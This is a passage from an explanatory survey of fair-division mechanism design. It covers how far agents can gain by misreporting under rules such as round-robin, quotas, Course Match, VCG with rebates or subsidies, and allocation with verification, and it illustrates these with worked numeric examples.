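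The test can miss lies that are easy and safe. Suppose each good goes to whoever reports the highest value for it, and reports have no upper limit. An agent who doubles all her values never loses and sometimes gains. But the test doesn't count this lie as obvious, because she gets everything in the best case and nothing in the worst whether or not she lies.

### How much a cautious liar must know

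Hartman, Segal-Halevi and Tao (2025), in *It's Not All Black and White*, consider agents who lie only when doing so can't leave them worse off. They define the risk-avoiding truthfulness degree (RAT-degree) of a mechanism as the smallest number of other agents whose reports, if known, could let an agent lie safely and profitably. Such a lie never leaves her worse off than honesty, whatever the remaining agents report, and sometimes leaves her better off. A degree of 0 means that she can lie this way without knowing anyone else's report. With *n* agents, a truthful mechanism has a degree of *n*, because even knowing all the other reports never makes lying profitable.

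| Rule | RAT-degree |
|---|---|
| Each good to the highest reported value | 0 |
| The same, with each agent's values scaled to the same total (three or more goods) | 1 |
| Round-robin, *n* + 1 to 2*n* goods | 1 |
| Round-robin, more than 2*n* goods | 0 or 1 |
| Leftmost leaves | 1 |
| Equal division of each stretch of cake, fixed order | 0 |
| Equal division of each stretch of cake, rotating order | *n* − 1 |
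| A new EF1 mechanism for indivisible goods | *n* − 1 |

Suppose the first agent in round-robin values two goods equally and the rest at zero. If she knows that the next agent wants only one of the two, she can safely take that one first and might still get the other on her next turn. This example depends on the tie. If agents never value two goods equally, Hartman and colleagues can show only that the degree is at most *n* − 2.

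The two versions of equal cake division differ only in who gets which part of each stretch. An agent who always gets the left end can safely hide a drop in her value from left to right, as Carla did with the 100-metre strip. If the order rotates from one stretch to the next, her position depends on how many boundaries the others' reports create, so the lie is risky if even one of those reports is unknown to her.

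The new EF1 mechanism also relies on uncertainty. It uses the digits of the highest reported value to decide which agent to favour and which to disfavour. It then picks the favoured agent's best allocation among the EF1 allocations in which nobody envies the disfavoured agent. A liar who doesn't know one of the reports risks turning herself from the favoured agent into the disfavoured one. The mechanism has no fast algorithm, and it must accept arbitrarily large values. Hartman and colleagues also designed a proportional and Pareto-optimal cake-cutting mechanism of degree *n* − 1 on similar principles, and it runs fast.

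The RAT-degree measures a liar's knowledge by the number of people whose reports she knows, but she may learn what she needs without knowing any individual's report. In the Harvard course draft, for example, students only needed to know which courses would fill. The degree also doesn't measure how much a liar can gain, so it complements the incentive ratio.

### When everyone misreports

Guarantees based on shares survive in equilibrium, but the previous section's argument for this doesn't cover EF1. The equilibria discussed here are pure Nash equilibria, in which agents don't randomize their reports.

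Round-robin always has at least one equilibrium that is EF1 by the true valuations. Aziz, Goldberg and Walsh found this equilibrium in 2017 for agents who never value two goods equally, and Amanatidis and colleagues extended the result to all additive valuations in 2021. In this equilibrium, everyone submits the same ranking, which lists the goods in the order honest agents would pick them. In the example with Carla and David, that order is x, y, z, w. David has no use for x, but because he ranks it first, Carla would lose it if she took y first. Neither can gain by deviating, and the allocation is the same as if both were honest.

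Amanatidis and colleagues also claimed that every equilibrium of round-robin is EF1 under the true valuations. This is correct for two agents. The first agent to pick could get at least half the total value by reporting honestly, so she gets at least half in equilibrium and feels no envy. The other agent can't affect the first pick, but he picks first from the remaining goods. He therefore gets at least half their value, and removing the first pick eliminates any envy.

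*Revisiting the Fairness of Pure Nash Equilibria of Round-Robin* (Amanatidis, Aziz and colleagues, 2026) showed that the claim is false for three or more agents. The original proof gradually replaced an agent's valuation with one that would make her report honest, but her report might not stay a best response throughout the replacement.

In their counterexample, Eva, Farid and Grace pick in that order from eight goods. Eva and Grace value all the goods equally. Farid values a, b and c at 8 each, x, y and z at 5 each, and p and q at 2 each. They report these rankings:

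- Eva: a, b, c, x, y, z, p, q
- Farid: x, y, z, a, b, c, p, q
- Grace: p, x, y, q, z, a, b, c

Eva gets a, b and c, Farid gets x, y and z, and Grace gets p and q. Farid values his own bundle at 15 and Eva's at 16 even with one of her goods removed, so the allocation is not EF1. Yet he can't do better. If he takes b, for example, Eva runs out of her favourites sooner, and she and Grace take two of the goods he values at 5. He then gets goods worth 8, 5 and 2, again totalling 15.

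If Farid reported honestly, he would get this same bundle and Eva would get a, c and z, an allocation that is EF1 for him. But he cares only about the value of his own bundle, so he has no reason to switch to an honest report.

### What survives in equilibrium

Amanatidis and colleagues proved in the same correction that every equilibrium of round-robin guarantees at least half of EF1. Suppose Farid envies Eva and considers ranking the goods in her equilibrium bundle first. In the equilibrium, Eva takes one of these goods each round. If Farid switched to the new ranking, about two of them would be taken each round, and he would always take the best one left. He could therefore get at least half the bundle's value, not counting one good that may be taken before his first turn. His equilibrium report is a best response, so the bundle he actually gets is worth at least as much.

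Every equilibrium is also proportional up to one good, meaning that each agent would reach her proportional share if she received one more good.

The best possible guarantee lies between half and two thirds of EF1. In one equilibrium with 101 agents, an agent values her own bundle at 200 and another agent's at 297, even after one good is removed from it. If she changes her report to take goods from that bundle, she loses at least three of her own for every two she takes. Larger examples bring the ratio between the two values as close to two thirds as desired. In all these examples, every agent but one values all the goods equally. Any ranking is a best response for those agents, and the unfair outcome arises only if they happen to submit particular rankings.

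Lying can even make an allocation fairer. Amanatidis and colleagues studied a version of cut-and-choose for indivisible goods that uses a fast method to divide the goods into two bundles. If both agents are honest, one may get only about five sixths of her MMS. But an equilibrium always exists, and in every equilibrium both agents get their full MMS and the allocation is EFX. The correction doesn't affect this result.

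*Round-Robin Beyond Additive Agents* (2023) also extended the guarantee of half of EF1 from additive valuations to valuations that are both subadditive and cancelable. The guarantee is weaker when agents' reports are only close to best responses. If no agent could get more than 1/*β* times her current value by changing her report, the allocation achieves at least *β*/2 of EF1. For example, if nobody could gain more than 25%, *β* is 0.8 and the guarantee is 40% of EF1.

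### Can agents find an equilibrium?

To find a best response, an agent generally has to know how everyone else ranks the goods, and even then the calculation can be hard. The equilibrium in which everyone submits the same ranking requires the agents to know each other's true preferences and to coordinate their misreports. Amanatidis and colleagues leave open how agents would reach an equilibrium.

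An honest agent always gets an allocation that is EF1 by her own valuation, whatever the others report. An agent whose report is a best response gets one that is at least 1/2-EF1 by her own valuation, even if the others' reports are not best responses. Agents who lie badly, as many participants did in the cake-cutting experiment by Kyropoulou and colleagues, have neither guarantee.

Tao and Yang argue that a small incentive ratio may be good enough in practice. The ratio describes the worst case, so typical gains from lying are probably smaller. To get those gains, a liar also has to learn the others' preferences and solve a hard problem. Huang and colleagues add that people don't always maximize their own value, and they consider even a ratio of 2 a reasonable limit on the temptation to lie.

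The Harvard draft is evidence against relying on this argument, because the trial run let most students misreport effectively without solving a hard problem. The argument is more convincing for a one-off division among people who know little about each other's tastes.

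## Do the impossibility results matter in typical or large instances?

The impossibility proofs use carefully chosen valuations, so they show that truthful mechanisms sometimes fail but not how often. When values are random and there are many goods, simple truthful mechanisms almost always avoid envy and lose only a moderate part of the total value. When there are many agents, each agent's report hardly affects the outcome, and several fair rules become nearly truthful.

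### Quotas when values are random

Halpern, Psomas and Zhang, in *Truthful Fair Division under Stochastic Valuations*, assume that each agent's value for each good is drawn independently from the same distribution. They compare a mechanism's expected total value with the maximum, which comes from giving each good to whoever values it most. They call a mechanism envy-free with high probability if the chance that its allocation is envy-free approaches 1 as the number of goods grows.

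Suppose Carla and David share 100 goods, and their values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. In a serial-quota mechanism, Carla might take her 40 favourites and leave David the other 60. Her goods are worth about 0.8 each to her, or 32 in total, and she values David's at 18. Her choices are unrelated to his tastes, so his goods are worth about 0.5 each to him, or 30 in total, and he values hers at 20. Neither envies the other, and their combined value of 62 is 93% of the maximum of about 66.7.

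Some distributions are less favourable. In the worst case for two agents, a good is worth 1 to an agent 59% of the time, hundreds very rarely, and almost nothing otherwise. The average value of a good is 1, and the rare high values contribute 0.41 of that. Giving each good to the agent who values it most yields about 1.66 per good on average.

When Carla picks, only her values determine who gets what. If David got everything, he would receive an average value of 1 per good. Giving a good to Carla instead raises this average only if it is a jackpot for her, which adds at most 0.41 per good, so the total is at most 1.41 per good, or 85.4% of the maximum. Halpern, Psomas and Zhang show that trades can't do better. Since deterministic truthful mechanisms for two agents consist only of picking and trading, none can guarantee more than (2 + √2)/4 ≈ 0.854 of the maximum for every distribution.

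When there are many goods, a quota of about 29% for the first agent achieves this fraction for every distribution. But if the goods have similar values, she will envy the agent who gets the other 71%. For every distribution where this happens, a quota just below half prevents envy and still secures 7/8 of the maximum. The allocator must choose between the two quotas based on what he knows about the distribution, because agents could influence a quota that depended on their reports.

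### The gambler and the prophet

The figure 0.854 also appears in a problem about gambling. A gambler sees a series of prizes one at a time and knows the distribution of their values. As each prize appears, he must either take it and stop or reject it for good. A prophet who knows all the values in advance takes the largest. A prophet inequality gives the fraction of the prophet's expected prize that the gambler can secure.

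Suppose two prizes have values spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the gambler takes the first if it is worth more than 0.6 and the second otherwise. He expects 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.62, while the prophet expects 0.667. These are Carla and David's figures per good, because each good works like one round of this game, with Carla's value as the first prize and David's as the second. Carla takes the good if it is among her top 40%, meaning it is worth more than about 0.6 to her. Otherwise David gets it, whatever it is worth to him.

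With more agents, each good passes down the line until someone takes it. If four agents have equal quotas, the first takes the best quarter of the goods, the second the best third of what remains, the third the best half, and the fourth everything left. The gambler's guarantee falls towards about 0.745 as the number of prizes grows, but never drops below it. Halpern, Psomas and Zhang conclude that for any distribution and any number of agents, some set of quotas achieves about 74.5% of the maximum. No choice of quotas can guarantee more for every number of agents. It is an open question whether another kind of truthful mechanism could.

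The quotas that secure 74.5% may cause envy. Nearly equal quotas are envy-free with high probability and secure at least half of the maximum. The last agent must get slightly more goods than the others because she can't choose hers, so they are worth only an average amount to her.

### Honesty on average

Quotas waste value because an agent who picks early doesn't know what the goods are worth to those who pick later. A rule that gave each good to the agent who reports the highest value for it would avoid this waste but reward exaggeration. Halpern, Psomas and Zhang instead give each good to the agent who ranks it highest.

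This ranking rule is not truthful. If Carla knows that David ranks a guitar last among 100 goods, she can rank it 99th, still get it, and use the higher place for something he also wants. But if she has no idea which goods he prefers, she is almost certain to get the good she ranks first, has about a 50% chance of getting the one she ranks 50th, and will almost never get the one she ranks last. These chances depend only on where she ranks a good, so she does best to rank the goods in their true order. The rule is therefore Bayesian incentive compatible.

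When there are many goods, rankings are almost as informative as values. A good that Carla ranks 20th out of 100 is probably worth about 0.8 to her. As the number of goods grows, the total value the rule achieves approaches the maximum, and the allocation is envy-free with high probability. The allocator doesn't need to know the distribution of values.

The agents' beliefs matter more. Each agent must expect the others to be honest and must consider every good equally likely to be popular. The Harvard students did not meet the second condition, because they had learned from the trial run which courses would fill. If Carla expects David to rank the piano first, she may do better to give up on it and use her top places for goods she can win. If agents' values come from different distributions, a weighted version of the rule is almost Pareto-optimal and still envy-free with high probability,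 but the allocator must know those distributions.

Gkatzelis and colleagues want honesty to be optimal under all beliefs that treat the goods alike, and the allocation to be fair for every set of reports. Round-robin illustrates why this is possible. Carla gained by taking y before x because she knew that David would leave x. If she thought every remaining good was equally likely to go next, she would have no reason to postpone her favourite. Gkatzelis and colleagues achieve EF1 in this way for any number of agents, but they also prove that for many measures of welfare, no Bayesian incentive-compatible mechanism can achieve the exact maximum.

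### When agents' values are correlated

Independent values are unrealistic if everyone tends to like the same goods. The mechanism of Garg and colleagues, which turns reports into bids that add up to 1, allows agents' values for the same good to be correlated. With equal entitlements, agent *i*'s chance of getting good *j* is

(log *b*ᵢⱼ + *c*)/(*nC*) + *r*ⱼ/*n*,

where *b*ᵢⱼ is her bid, *r*ⱼ is the part of the good left over after all agents receive their first terms, and the constants *c* and *C* keep the first term between 0 and 1/*n*. Everyone gets the same share of the leftover part, so it doesn't affect envy.

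If an agent's chance of winning a good rose in proportion to her bid, rather than with the logarithm of her bid, she would bid as much as possible on her favourite goods. Two agents with the same favourites would then have the same chance of winning each good, even if they disagreed about all the others. With the logarithm, an honest agent's bids reflect all her values, so whenever two agents disagree, each has a better chance of winning the goods she values relatively more. The mechanism draws a winner for each good separately, and when there are enough goods, these small advantages outweigh the randomness of the draws.

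The number of goods must be of order *n* log *n* for *n* agents, so the number per agent grows with log *n*. However, the constants in the proof are very large. For ten agents with values drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, the proof needs about 54 million goods, though far fewer would probably be enough.

### Honesty in a crowd

Having many agents can also remove the incentive to lie. In the earlier example with land and water, David raised his value from 0.50 to 0.62 by exaggerating how much he valued land, which made water cheaper. Suppose there are five Carlas, five Davids, and five times as much land and water. If one David exaggerates, he spends all his tokens on land, and the other four Davids buy the water at the old prices. At those prices, a token buys him the same value in land as in water, so he gets 0.50 whatever he reports.

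Azevedo and Budish (2019) call a mechanism strategyproof in the large if honesty is approximately optimal once there are enough agents. This must hold whenever the other agents' reports are drawn independently from the same distribution and every possible report has some chance. An agent may therefore know how popular each good is, but not exactly what the others will report.

An envy-free mechanism that treats all agents alike has this property. An agent who copies someone else's report gets whatever the mechanism assigns to that report. In a small group, her switch might also change what the mechanism assigns to each report, but in a large group this effect is negligible. She can therefore get only what another agent already has, and envy-freeness means that she doesn't prefer it to her own.

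The Harvard draft shows that large size alone doesn't remove the incentive to misreport. In the earlier example with two popular courses, honest students who ranked course 1 first had a one-in-three chance of getting both, while those who ranked course 2 first had a three-in-four chance. A student in the first group who cares mainly about getting both envies the second group, and she can join it by swapping two courses in her ranking, however many students there are.

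When goods are indivisible, such as places on a popular course, some envy can be unavoidable. Azevedo and Budish's supplementary appendix therefore uses a test weaker than envy-freeness for mechanisms that break ties by lottery, which requires that no agent envy another in the same group who has a worse lottery number. *Undergraduate Course Allocation through Competitive Markets* (2024) applies this test to a mechanism that treats some groups of students differently from others, and proves that the mechanism is strategyproof in the large.

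Lotteries over whole bundles create a further difficulty, because they can be impossible to carry out together even when they match supply on average. *Fairness and Incentives in Combinatorial Assignment* (Echenique, Erlanson and Vakarova, 2026) gives the example of two students who share two rooms over four years. The first is promised the same room for all four years, chosen by a coin toss. The second is promised a switch of rooms every year, with her starting room chosen by a coin toss. Each room houses one student per year on average, but both promises can't be kept, because the second student must take the room the first doesn't have and so would also stay in one room for all four years.

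Echenique and colleagues proved that a lottery over complete allocations can be envy-free and Pareto-optimal ex ante. Their mechanism starts with such a lottery for an idealized, infinitely large population. For the actual population, it chooses a Pareto-optimal lottery as close as possible to the idealized one. As the population grows, envy and the gain from lying shrink toward zero, provided the reports resemble those of the idealized population.

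In one respect, this guarantee is stronger than strategyproofness in the large. It holds for each such set of reports, not only on average, even if the others are lying. But the allocator must know in advance roughly how tastes are distributed, whereas strategyproofness in the large covers every distribution.

### Course Match

The Wharton School allocates courses with a mechanism called approximate competitive equilibrium from equal incomes, which Eric Budish proposed in 2011. It replaced an auction that used fake money. Budish, Cachon and colleagues (2017), in *Course Match*, describe the system that runs it, which served about 1,700 students and up to 350 courses a semester. It works as follows:

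1. Students rate the courses and can adjust the ratings for pairs of courses that go well or badly together.
2. Each student receives a budget of fake money. The budgets are almost equal, but no two are the same.
3. A computer searches for prices at which demand matches the number of places as closely as possible when every student gets the best timetable she can afford.

The budgets differ slightly because if two students with the same budget want the last place on a course, any price lets both or neither of them buy it. A student can afford the timetable of anyone with a smaller budget, so she doesn't envy them. She might envy someone with a larger budget, but the difference is so small that she could afford that person's timetable with one course removed. The mechanism is therefore EF1 as well as strategyproof in the large. Knowing which courses are popular helps a student much less than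 in the Harvard draft, since she pays the same price for a course wherever she ranks it.

Students must still be able to describe what they want. Budish and Judd Kessler tested whether they could in experiments before the school adopted the mechanism, and Budish says the experiments helped bring it into use. Wharton students reported their preferences and then chose between pairs of timetables. They preferred the new mechanism's timetables to the auction's and envied each other less under the new mechanism. But some choices contradicted their reports, and these mistakes noticeably harmed the mechanism's results. Students had more trouble stating how much they valued courses than ranking them.

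In *Practical algorithms and experimentally validated incentives for equilibrium-based fair division (A-CEEI)*, Budish, Gao and colleagues (2023) developed a much faster algorithm and used it to test the mechanism on real preferences. They found that students could also sometimes gain from simple, plausible lies, even though the mechanism was strategyproof in the large. A stricter condition on envy removed most of these opportunities, and a variant of the new algorithm is now in use.

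One likely reason for the gap is that the theory lets the number of students grow while the set of possible reports stays fixed, so that many students submit each report. With 350 courses, there are more than 40 billion possible sets of five, so any two of 1,700 students will rarely submit the same report. A single report can also change which approximate solution the computer finds. *Efficiency, Envy, and Incentives in Combinatorial Assignment* (2025) addresses the second problem by adding randomness to the approximation, so that one agent's report is very unlikely to change it much. In a large enough market, honest reporting is then almost certain to be a dominant strategy for every agent at once.

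### Where the averages mislead

Chance matters much more when there are few goods. If Carla and David share ten goods, with quotas of four and six, David envies Carla 14% of the time, compared with less than 0.1% for 100 goods. Garg and colleagues cite an analysis of Spliddit in which over 70% of the instances had an envy-free allocation, as did 93% of those with at least three goods per agent. Even when an envy-free allocation exists, a truthful mechanism may not choose it. In Ana and Ben's inheritance, if Ana picks one good first and Ben gets the other three, the result is Allocation A, which is envy-free. If Ben picks first instead and takes the piano, Ana gets the other three goods, worth 40 points to her, and envies him.

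Similar tastes also cause envy. Suppose Carla and David value all 100 goods identically. If Carla picks 40 and David gets the other 60, he values his own goods at 18 and hers at 32. A quota of 29 for Carla would give each of them about 25. For two agents with correlated values, Halpern, Psomas and Zhang choose the first picker and her quota so that she gets just over half of her total value. The other agent values the first picker's goods at less than half of the total, unless the two rank the goods identically. It is an open question whether this extends to envy-freeness for three or more agents. Total value is also a poor guide to fairness when tastes are identical, because giving everything to one agent maximizes it.

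A single very valuable good, like the painting that both heirs wanted, can make envy unavoidable, no matter how many less valuable goods there are to divide. Garg and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that no good is worth vastly more than the average one.

Even with many goods, quotas chosen for typical values don't protect an agent with unusual values, such as the earlier agent who wanted only five of 1,000 goods and chose last.

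## Can payments or checks replace truthful reports?

Most of the impossibility results so far assume that the allocator can't use money and can't check what the goods are worth to the agents. Payments let him make honest reporting optimal for the agents and still achieve the highest total value, but someone has to supply or receive the money. If he can check reports, he may not need payments, though he can only check facts that someone other than the agent can observe.

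### Paying for the loss to others

Suppose Carla values a painting at $10 and David values it at $6. In a second-price auction, whoever reports the higher value gets the painting and pays the amount the other person reported. Carla wins and pays $6, so she gains $4. Her report doesn't affect the price, and she would lose the painting if she reported less than $6. David could win only by reporting more than $10, and he would then pay $10 for something worth $6 to him.

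The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) mechanism extends this idea to any number of goods. It picks the allocation *x* with the highest total reported value and charges agent *i*

*p*ᵢ = Σ *v*ⱼ(*y*) − Σ *v*ⱼ(*x*),

where both sums run over the other agents *j*, and *y* is the allocation that would be best for them if she were absent. She therefore pays for the loss she causes them. Her value minus her payment is *v*ᵢ(*x*) + Σ *v*ⱼ(*x*) − Σ *v*ⱼ(*y*). Her report doesn't affect the last sum. The other terms add up to the total value, which the mechanism maximizes if she is honest.

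With additive valuations, VCG amounts to a separate second-price auction for each good, and nobody envies anyone else. If Ana's and Ben's points were money, Ana would pay 30 for the piano, Ben would pay 40 for the other three goods, and each would gain 30.

With other valuations, VCG can cause envy. *Truth and Envy with Capacitated Valuations* (Cohen, Feldman and colleagues, 2010) gives an example with two goods, a and b. Carla can use only one good and values either at 2. David values a at 1, b at 2, and both together at 3. The mechanism gives Carla a and David b. Without Carla, David would also get a, which he values at 1, so she pays 1. David pays nothing, because Carla has no use for a second good. She would rather have b for free than a for 1, so she envies him. The paper also proves that VCG causes no envy if values are additive up to a limit on the number of goods and everyone has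 the same limit.

### Handing the money back

In a sale, the seller can keep the payments, but an inheritance has no seller. If Ana and Ben's payments of 70 left the family, each would gain only 30, less than the 50 each would expect from a coin toss for the whole inheritance.

Returning the money can create a new reason to lie. If Carla and David split the auction revenue equally, David can report 9 instead of 6 and raise his half from 3 to 4.5. So an agent's rebate must not depend on her own report, as *An Interpretable Automated Mechanism Design Framework with Large Language Models* (2025) explains.

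With two agents, no such rebates can always return exactly what the auction raises. Let Carla's rebate be *r*(*d*) when David reports *d*, and let David's be *s*(*c*) when Carla reports *c*. If either reports 0, the auction raises nothing, so *r*(0) + *s*(0), *r*(10) + *s*(0) and *r*(0) + *s*(10) must all be 0. It follows that *r*(10) = *r*(0) and *s*(10) = *s*(0), so the rebates also add up to 0 when both report 10, even though the auction then raises 10.

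A different payment rule wouldn't help. Bengt Holmström showed in 1979 that, for a broad range of valuations, every truthful mechanism that maximizes total value is VCG plus a rebate or charge that doesn't depend on the agent's own report.

With three or more agents, most of the money can go back to them. Suppose Eva also wants the painting and values it at 4, and each of the three receives a third of the lower of the other two reports. Carla and David get 1.33 each and Eva gets 2, which returns 4.67 of the 6 that Carla pays. However, David envies Eva, because neither has the painting and her rebate is larger. *Asymptotically Optimal Public Project Redistribution without Bounded Precision* (2026) studies how to minimize the worst-case loss when a group decides on a public project.

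The allocator can also avoid any loss of money by accepting a lower total value. *Balanced Ranking Mechanisms* (2016) studies truthful mechanisms for a single good in which the payments always add up to zero. One simple such mechanism picks one person at random, auctions the painting to the other two, and gives the first person the revenue. But a third of the time, it excludes Carla, who values the painting most, from the auction.

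### Subsidies from outside

When someone outside the group provides subsidies, an allocation is envy-free if no agent prefers another's bundle and subsidy to her own. Subsidies can't make every allocation envy-free. In Allocation C, where Ana has the painting and the clock and Ben has the piano and the rug, Ana would need a subsidy at least 36 larger than Ben's to stop envying him, but he would need one at least 20 larger than hers. Panchapakesan and Vaish (2026), in *Best-of-Both-Worlds Fair Division via Subsidies*, state that subsidies can remove all envy exactly when no reassignment of the same bundles would raise the total value. Allocation B meets this condition, and a subsidy of 20 to Ben is enough to make it envy-free.

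Panchapakesan and Vaish also connect subsidies to lotteries. If, for every rescaling of each agent's values, some EF1 allocation passes this test, then some lottery over EF1 allocations is envy-free ex ante without money. Their theorem doesn't cover whether agents would report honestly.

If everyone is honest, valuations are additive, and no good is worth more than 1, a subsidy of at most 1 per agent is always enough. *Optimal Subsidy Bounds for Goods and Chores* (2026) extends this bound to mixtures of goods and chores.

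Truthfulness can require subsidies for agents who envy nobody. Goko, Igarashi and colleagues (2021), in *Fair and Truthful Mechanism with Limited Subsidy*, consider two agents and one good, which each agent values at either 1 or 0. If both want the good, the one who misses out must receive 1 to avoid envy. If that agent doesn't want the good, she envies nobody but must still receive 1, because otherwise she would pretend to want it to get the payment.

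Their subsidized egalitarian mechanism works for matroid-rank valuations, in which each extra good adds 0 or 1. It starts from any maximum Nash welfare allocation that gives nobody a useless good. It then pays 1 to each agent who meets two conditions:

- She has as few goods as she would have in any such allocation.
- Someone else has more goods than she does.

No agent receives a subsidy of more than 1, and the subsidies total at most *n* − 1. Neither limit can be lowered, because if *n* agents all want a single good, each of the *n* − 1 who miss out needs a subsidy of 1.

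In an earlier example, Carla wanted a, b, c and d, David wanted c, d and e, and nobody wanted f. One of them gets three goods and the other gets two, depending on how the mechanism breaks the tie. The agent with two goods also receives a subsidy of 1, so both end up with 3. If David hides that he wants e, he and Carla get two goods each and no subsidy, so he ends up with 2. If he falsely claims to want f, each gets three goods, but David values only two of his.

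The mechanism works because an agent's number of goods differs by at most one between these allocations, and the subsidy makes up the difference. Goko and colleagues compare this to paying everyone 1 in advance and taking it back from the agents the allocation favours. The mechanism is truthful and envy-free, and it maximises total value.

The mechanism must be free to leave unwanted goods unallocated. Goko and colleagues proved that a truthful, envy-free mechanism that maximizes Nash welfare may need a subsidy of one-sixth the number of goods if it must allocate every good, even with two agents and binary valuations.

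For additive valuations, a subsidy of 1 per agent may not be enough to eliminate envy if the allocation must also maximize total value, even if everyone is honest. Suppose Carla values each of ten goods at 1 and David values each at 0.99. Maximizing total value means giving Carla everything, so David needs a subsidy of 9.9 to stop envying her. Splitting the goods equally would need no subsidy and would lower the total value by only 0.05.

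An allocator who insists on the highest total value can give each agent *m* in advance, where *m* is the number of goods, and then run VCG. Here David keeps his advance of 10, and Carla pays 9.9 of hers. This is truthful and envy-free for additive valuations, but each subsidy can be as large as *m*. Goko and colleagues leave open whether a truthful and envy-free mechanism could use smaller subsidies if it had to allocate every good but not maximize total value. Michal Feldman and John Lai proved that if extra goods can add less value the more an agent already has, no amount of money is always enough to combine truthfulness and envy-freeness with the highest total value.

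### Where payments are unwelcome

All these mechanisms assume that money is worth the same to everyone. A rich heir may outbid a poor one for a piano that the poor heir wants more. An auction for places at a free public school would favour wealthy families in the same way. The estate's cash could fund subsidies, but the heirs own that cash too, so whatever is left has to be divided without giving them a new reason to lie.

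*Optimal Allocation with Costly Verification* (Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman, 2014) gives the example of a government that decides where to build a hospital. If the hospital is partly meant to serve the poor, charging the towns for it would defeat that purpose. *Non-Monetary Mechanism Design without Priors* (Dai, Blanchard and Jaillet, 2025) adds the examples of food banks and non-profits that share computers, where payments could worsen inequality or undermine the organization's mission.

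Artificial currency avoids the problem of wealth, but unspent tokens have no value outside the system. The argument for VCG depends on every unit an agent saves being a gain, so it doesn't carry over. When the same agents share goods repeatedly, they can spend saved tokens later, and honesty can be approximately optimal. But Dai and colleagues note that to set the budgets, the allocator then needs to know how the agents' values are distributed.

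### Checking values after the allocation

Some allocators can find out what a good is worth once someone has it. *Mechanisms for Fair Allocation Problems* (Greco and Scarcello, 2014) designs payments for this situation. The motivation was Italy's assessment of research from 2004 to 2010, which an earlier version of the paper (2012) describes in more detail. Researchers rated their own publications, and each institution used the ratings to choose up to three per researcher to submit. It could submit a joint paper under only one author's name. A national agency then scored the submitted papers, and the scores affected funding.

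Suppose Carla and David may each submit one paper. Their joint paper deserves a score of 10, Carla's own paper 6 and David's own paper 4. The institution does best by submitting the joint paper under David's name and Carla's own paper under hers, for a total of 16. If authors get credit for the papers under their names, Carla gets 6. But if she rates her own paper at 1, the institution submits the joint paper under her name and David's own paper under his. Her credit rises to 10, the total falls to 14, and the agency never sees the paper she underrated.

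Greco and Scarcello remove this incentive by transferring credit after the agency has scored the submitted papers. With two authors, each receives the average of the best score she could get alone and the amount she adds to the best score the other could get alone. Both numbers depend only on the submitted papers. If Carla is honest, she could get 10 alone and adds 16 − 10 = 6, so her credit is 8. David's is also 8, so he transfers 2 to her. If she lies, she could still get 10 alone but adds only 14 − 10 = 4, so her credit is 7.

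For larger groups, the rule averages what an agent adds across all the orders in which the group could form. This average is the agent's Shapley value. Greco and Scarcello proved that honesty is optimal because any subgroup can do as well with just the goods in the best overall allocation as with all the goods. With an honest report, the selected goods are therefore best for every subgroup the agent might join, and her report cannot change what the others could achieve without her.

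The mechanism is truthful and envy-free, maximizes total value, and leaves no money left over. This combination is impossible without checks, because without them a payment can depend on an agent's value only through her report. The mechanism also doesn't punish anyone for a wrong rating. Greco and Scarcello argue that universities could hardly fine professors for overrating their papers without proof of bad faith, and that the agency's scores may contain errors too. Small errors change the outcome only slightly. The exact payments are very hard to compute for large groups, but random sampling gives good approximations.

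### When checks are costly

Ben-Porath and colleagues consider an allocator who has one good to give away and can't use payments. Each agent wants the good and privately knows how much the allocator would benefit from giving it to her. The allocator can learn the true figure before he decides, but each check has a cost.

Under the best rule, the allocator chooses a favoured agent and a threshold. If no other agent's claim, minus the cost of checking it, exceeds the threshold, the favoured agent gets the good without a check. Otherwise, the allocator checks the agent with the highest claim net of this cost, who may be the favoured agent, and gives her the good if her claim is true.

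Suppose two towns want a hospital. The benefit of building it in either town is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and a check costs 0.08. The cutoff *t* for the other town's claim makes the government indifferent between giving the hospital to the favoured town unchecked, for an average benefit of 0.5, and checking the higher claim:

0.5 = (1 + *t*²)/2 − 0.08.

This gives *t* = 0.4. If the other town claims less than 0.4, the favoured town gets the hospital. If it claims more, the government checks the town with the higher claim. The average results are as follows:

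| Rule | Benefit minus checking costs |
|---|---|
| Choose a town at random | 0.500 |
| Always check the higher claim | 0.587 |
| Favoured-agent rule | 0.608 |
| Know both benefits for free | 0.667 |

Neither town gains by lying. The town that isn't favoured can get the hospital only if a check confirms its claim. The favoured town's claim matters only when the other town's claim exceeds 0.4, and the favoured town then also needs a successful check to get the hospital.

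The favoured town gets the hospital 58% of the time. Since the towns are alike, the government can pick the favoured town by coin toss, giving each an equal chance without lowering the average benefit. If the towns differed, it should favour one that was more expensive to check, or whose benefit was likely to be higher or less uncertain. Any fairness between the towns is incidental, because the rule is chosen to maximize the government's benefit.

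An allocator can threaten to refuse the good to a liar only if he checks claims before allocating it. *Optimal Allocation with Ex-post Verification and Limited Penalties* (Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk, 2017) studies checks made after the allocation, when the allocator can take back only part of the good's value. If he can take back half the value, someone with a weak claim needs at least half the chance of winning that someone with a strong claim has, or she would do better to lie. With many agents, the best rule shortlists everyone above a threshold and a fraction of those below it, then picks a winner from the shortlist at random.

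### Too few checks

Taori (2026), in *Optimal Sequential Assignment with Capacity Constrained Verification*, considers an employer who has fewer checks than jobs and must decide on each applicant as she arrives. Suppose three applicants arrive for two jobs, the employer can check only one, and each applicant's quality is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. He could hire the first unchecked, then check and hire the second if she claims more than 0.5, and otherwise hire the third. The average total quality is 0.5 + 0.625 = 1.125. He could instead check the first applicant if she claims more than 0.5. Half the time he hires her, at an average quality of 0.75, and then hires one more applicant unchecked. Otherwise he hires both of the others. The average total is again 1.125. Taori proved that this tie always arises when jobs outnumber the remaining checks and there are still more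 applicants than jobs. If there are as many checks as jobs, the employer does better to check high claims from the start.

When goods are allocated repeatedly, the allocator can use checks even if he can never take a good back. In the mechanism of Dai and colleagues, he hands out one item per round, occasionally audits the winner afterwards, and uses later rounds to penalize lying. He doesn't need to know how the agents' values are distributed, and the distributions can differ from agent to agent, unlike in the rule by Yin and colleagues.

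For a fixed number of agents, the total value lost over all rounds stays below a limit that doesn't depend on the number of rounds. The expected number of audits grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds, so going from 1,000 rounds to a million at most doubles the bound on audits, apart from constants. Dai and colleagues also extended the mechanism to audits that contain random errors or that agents can distort. But the mechanism is designed to maximize total value, so an agent with low values can receive very little.

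### What an auditor can see

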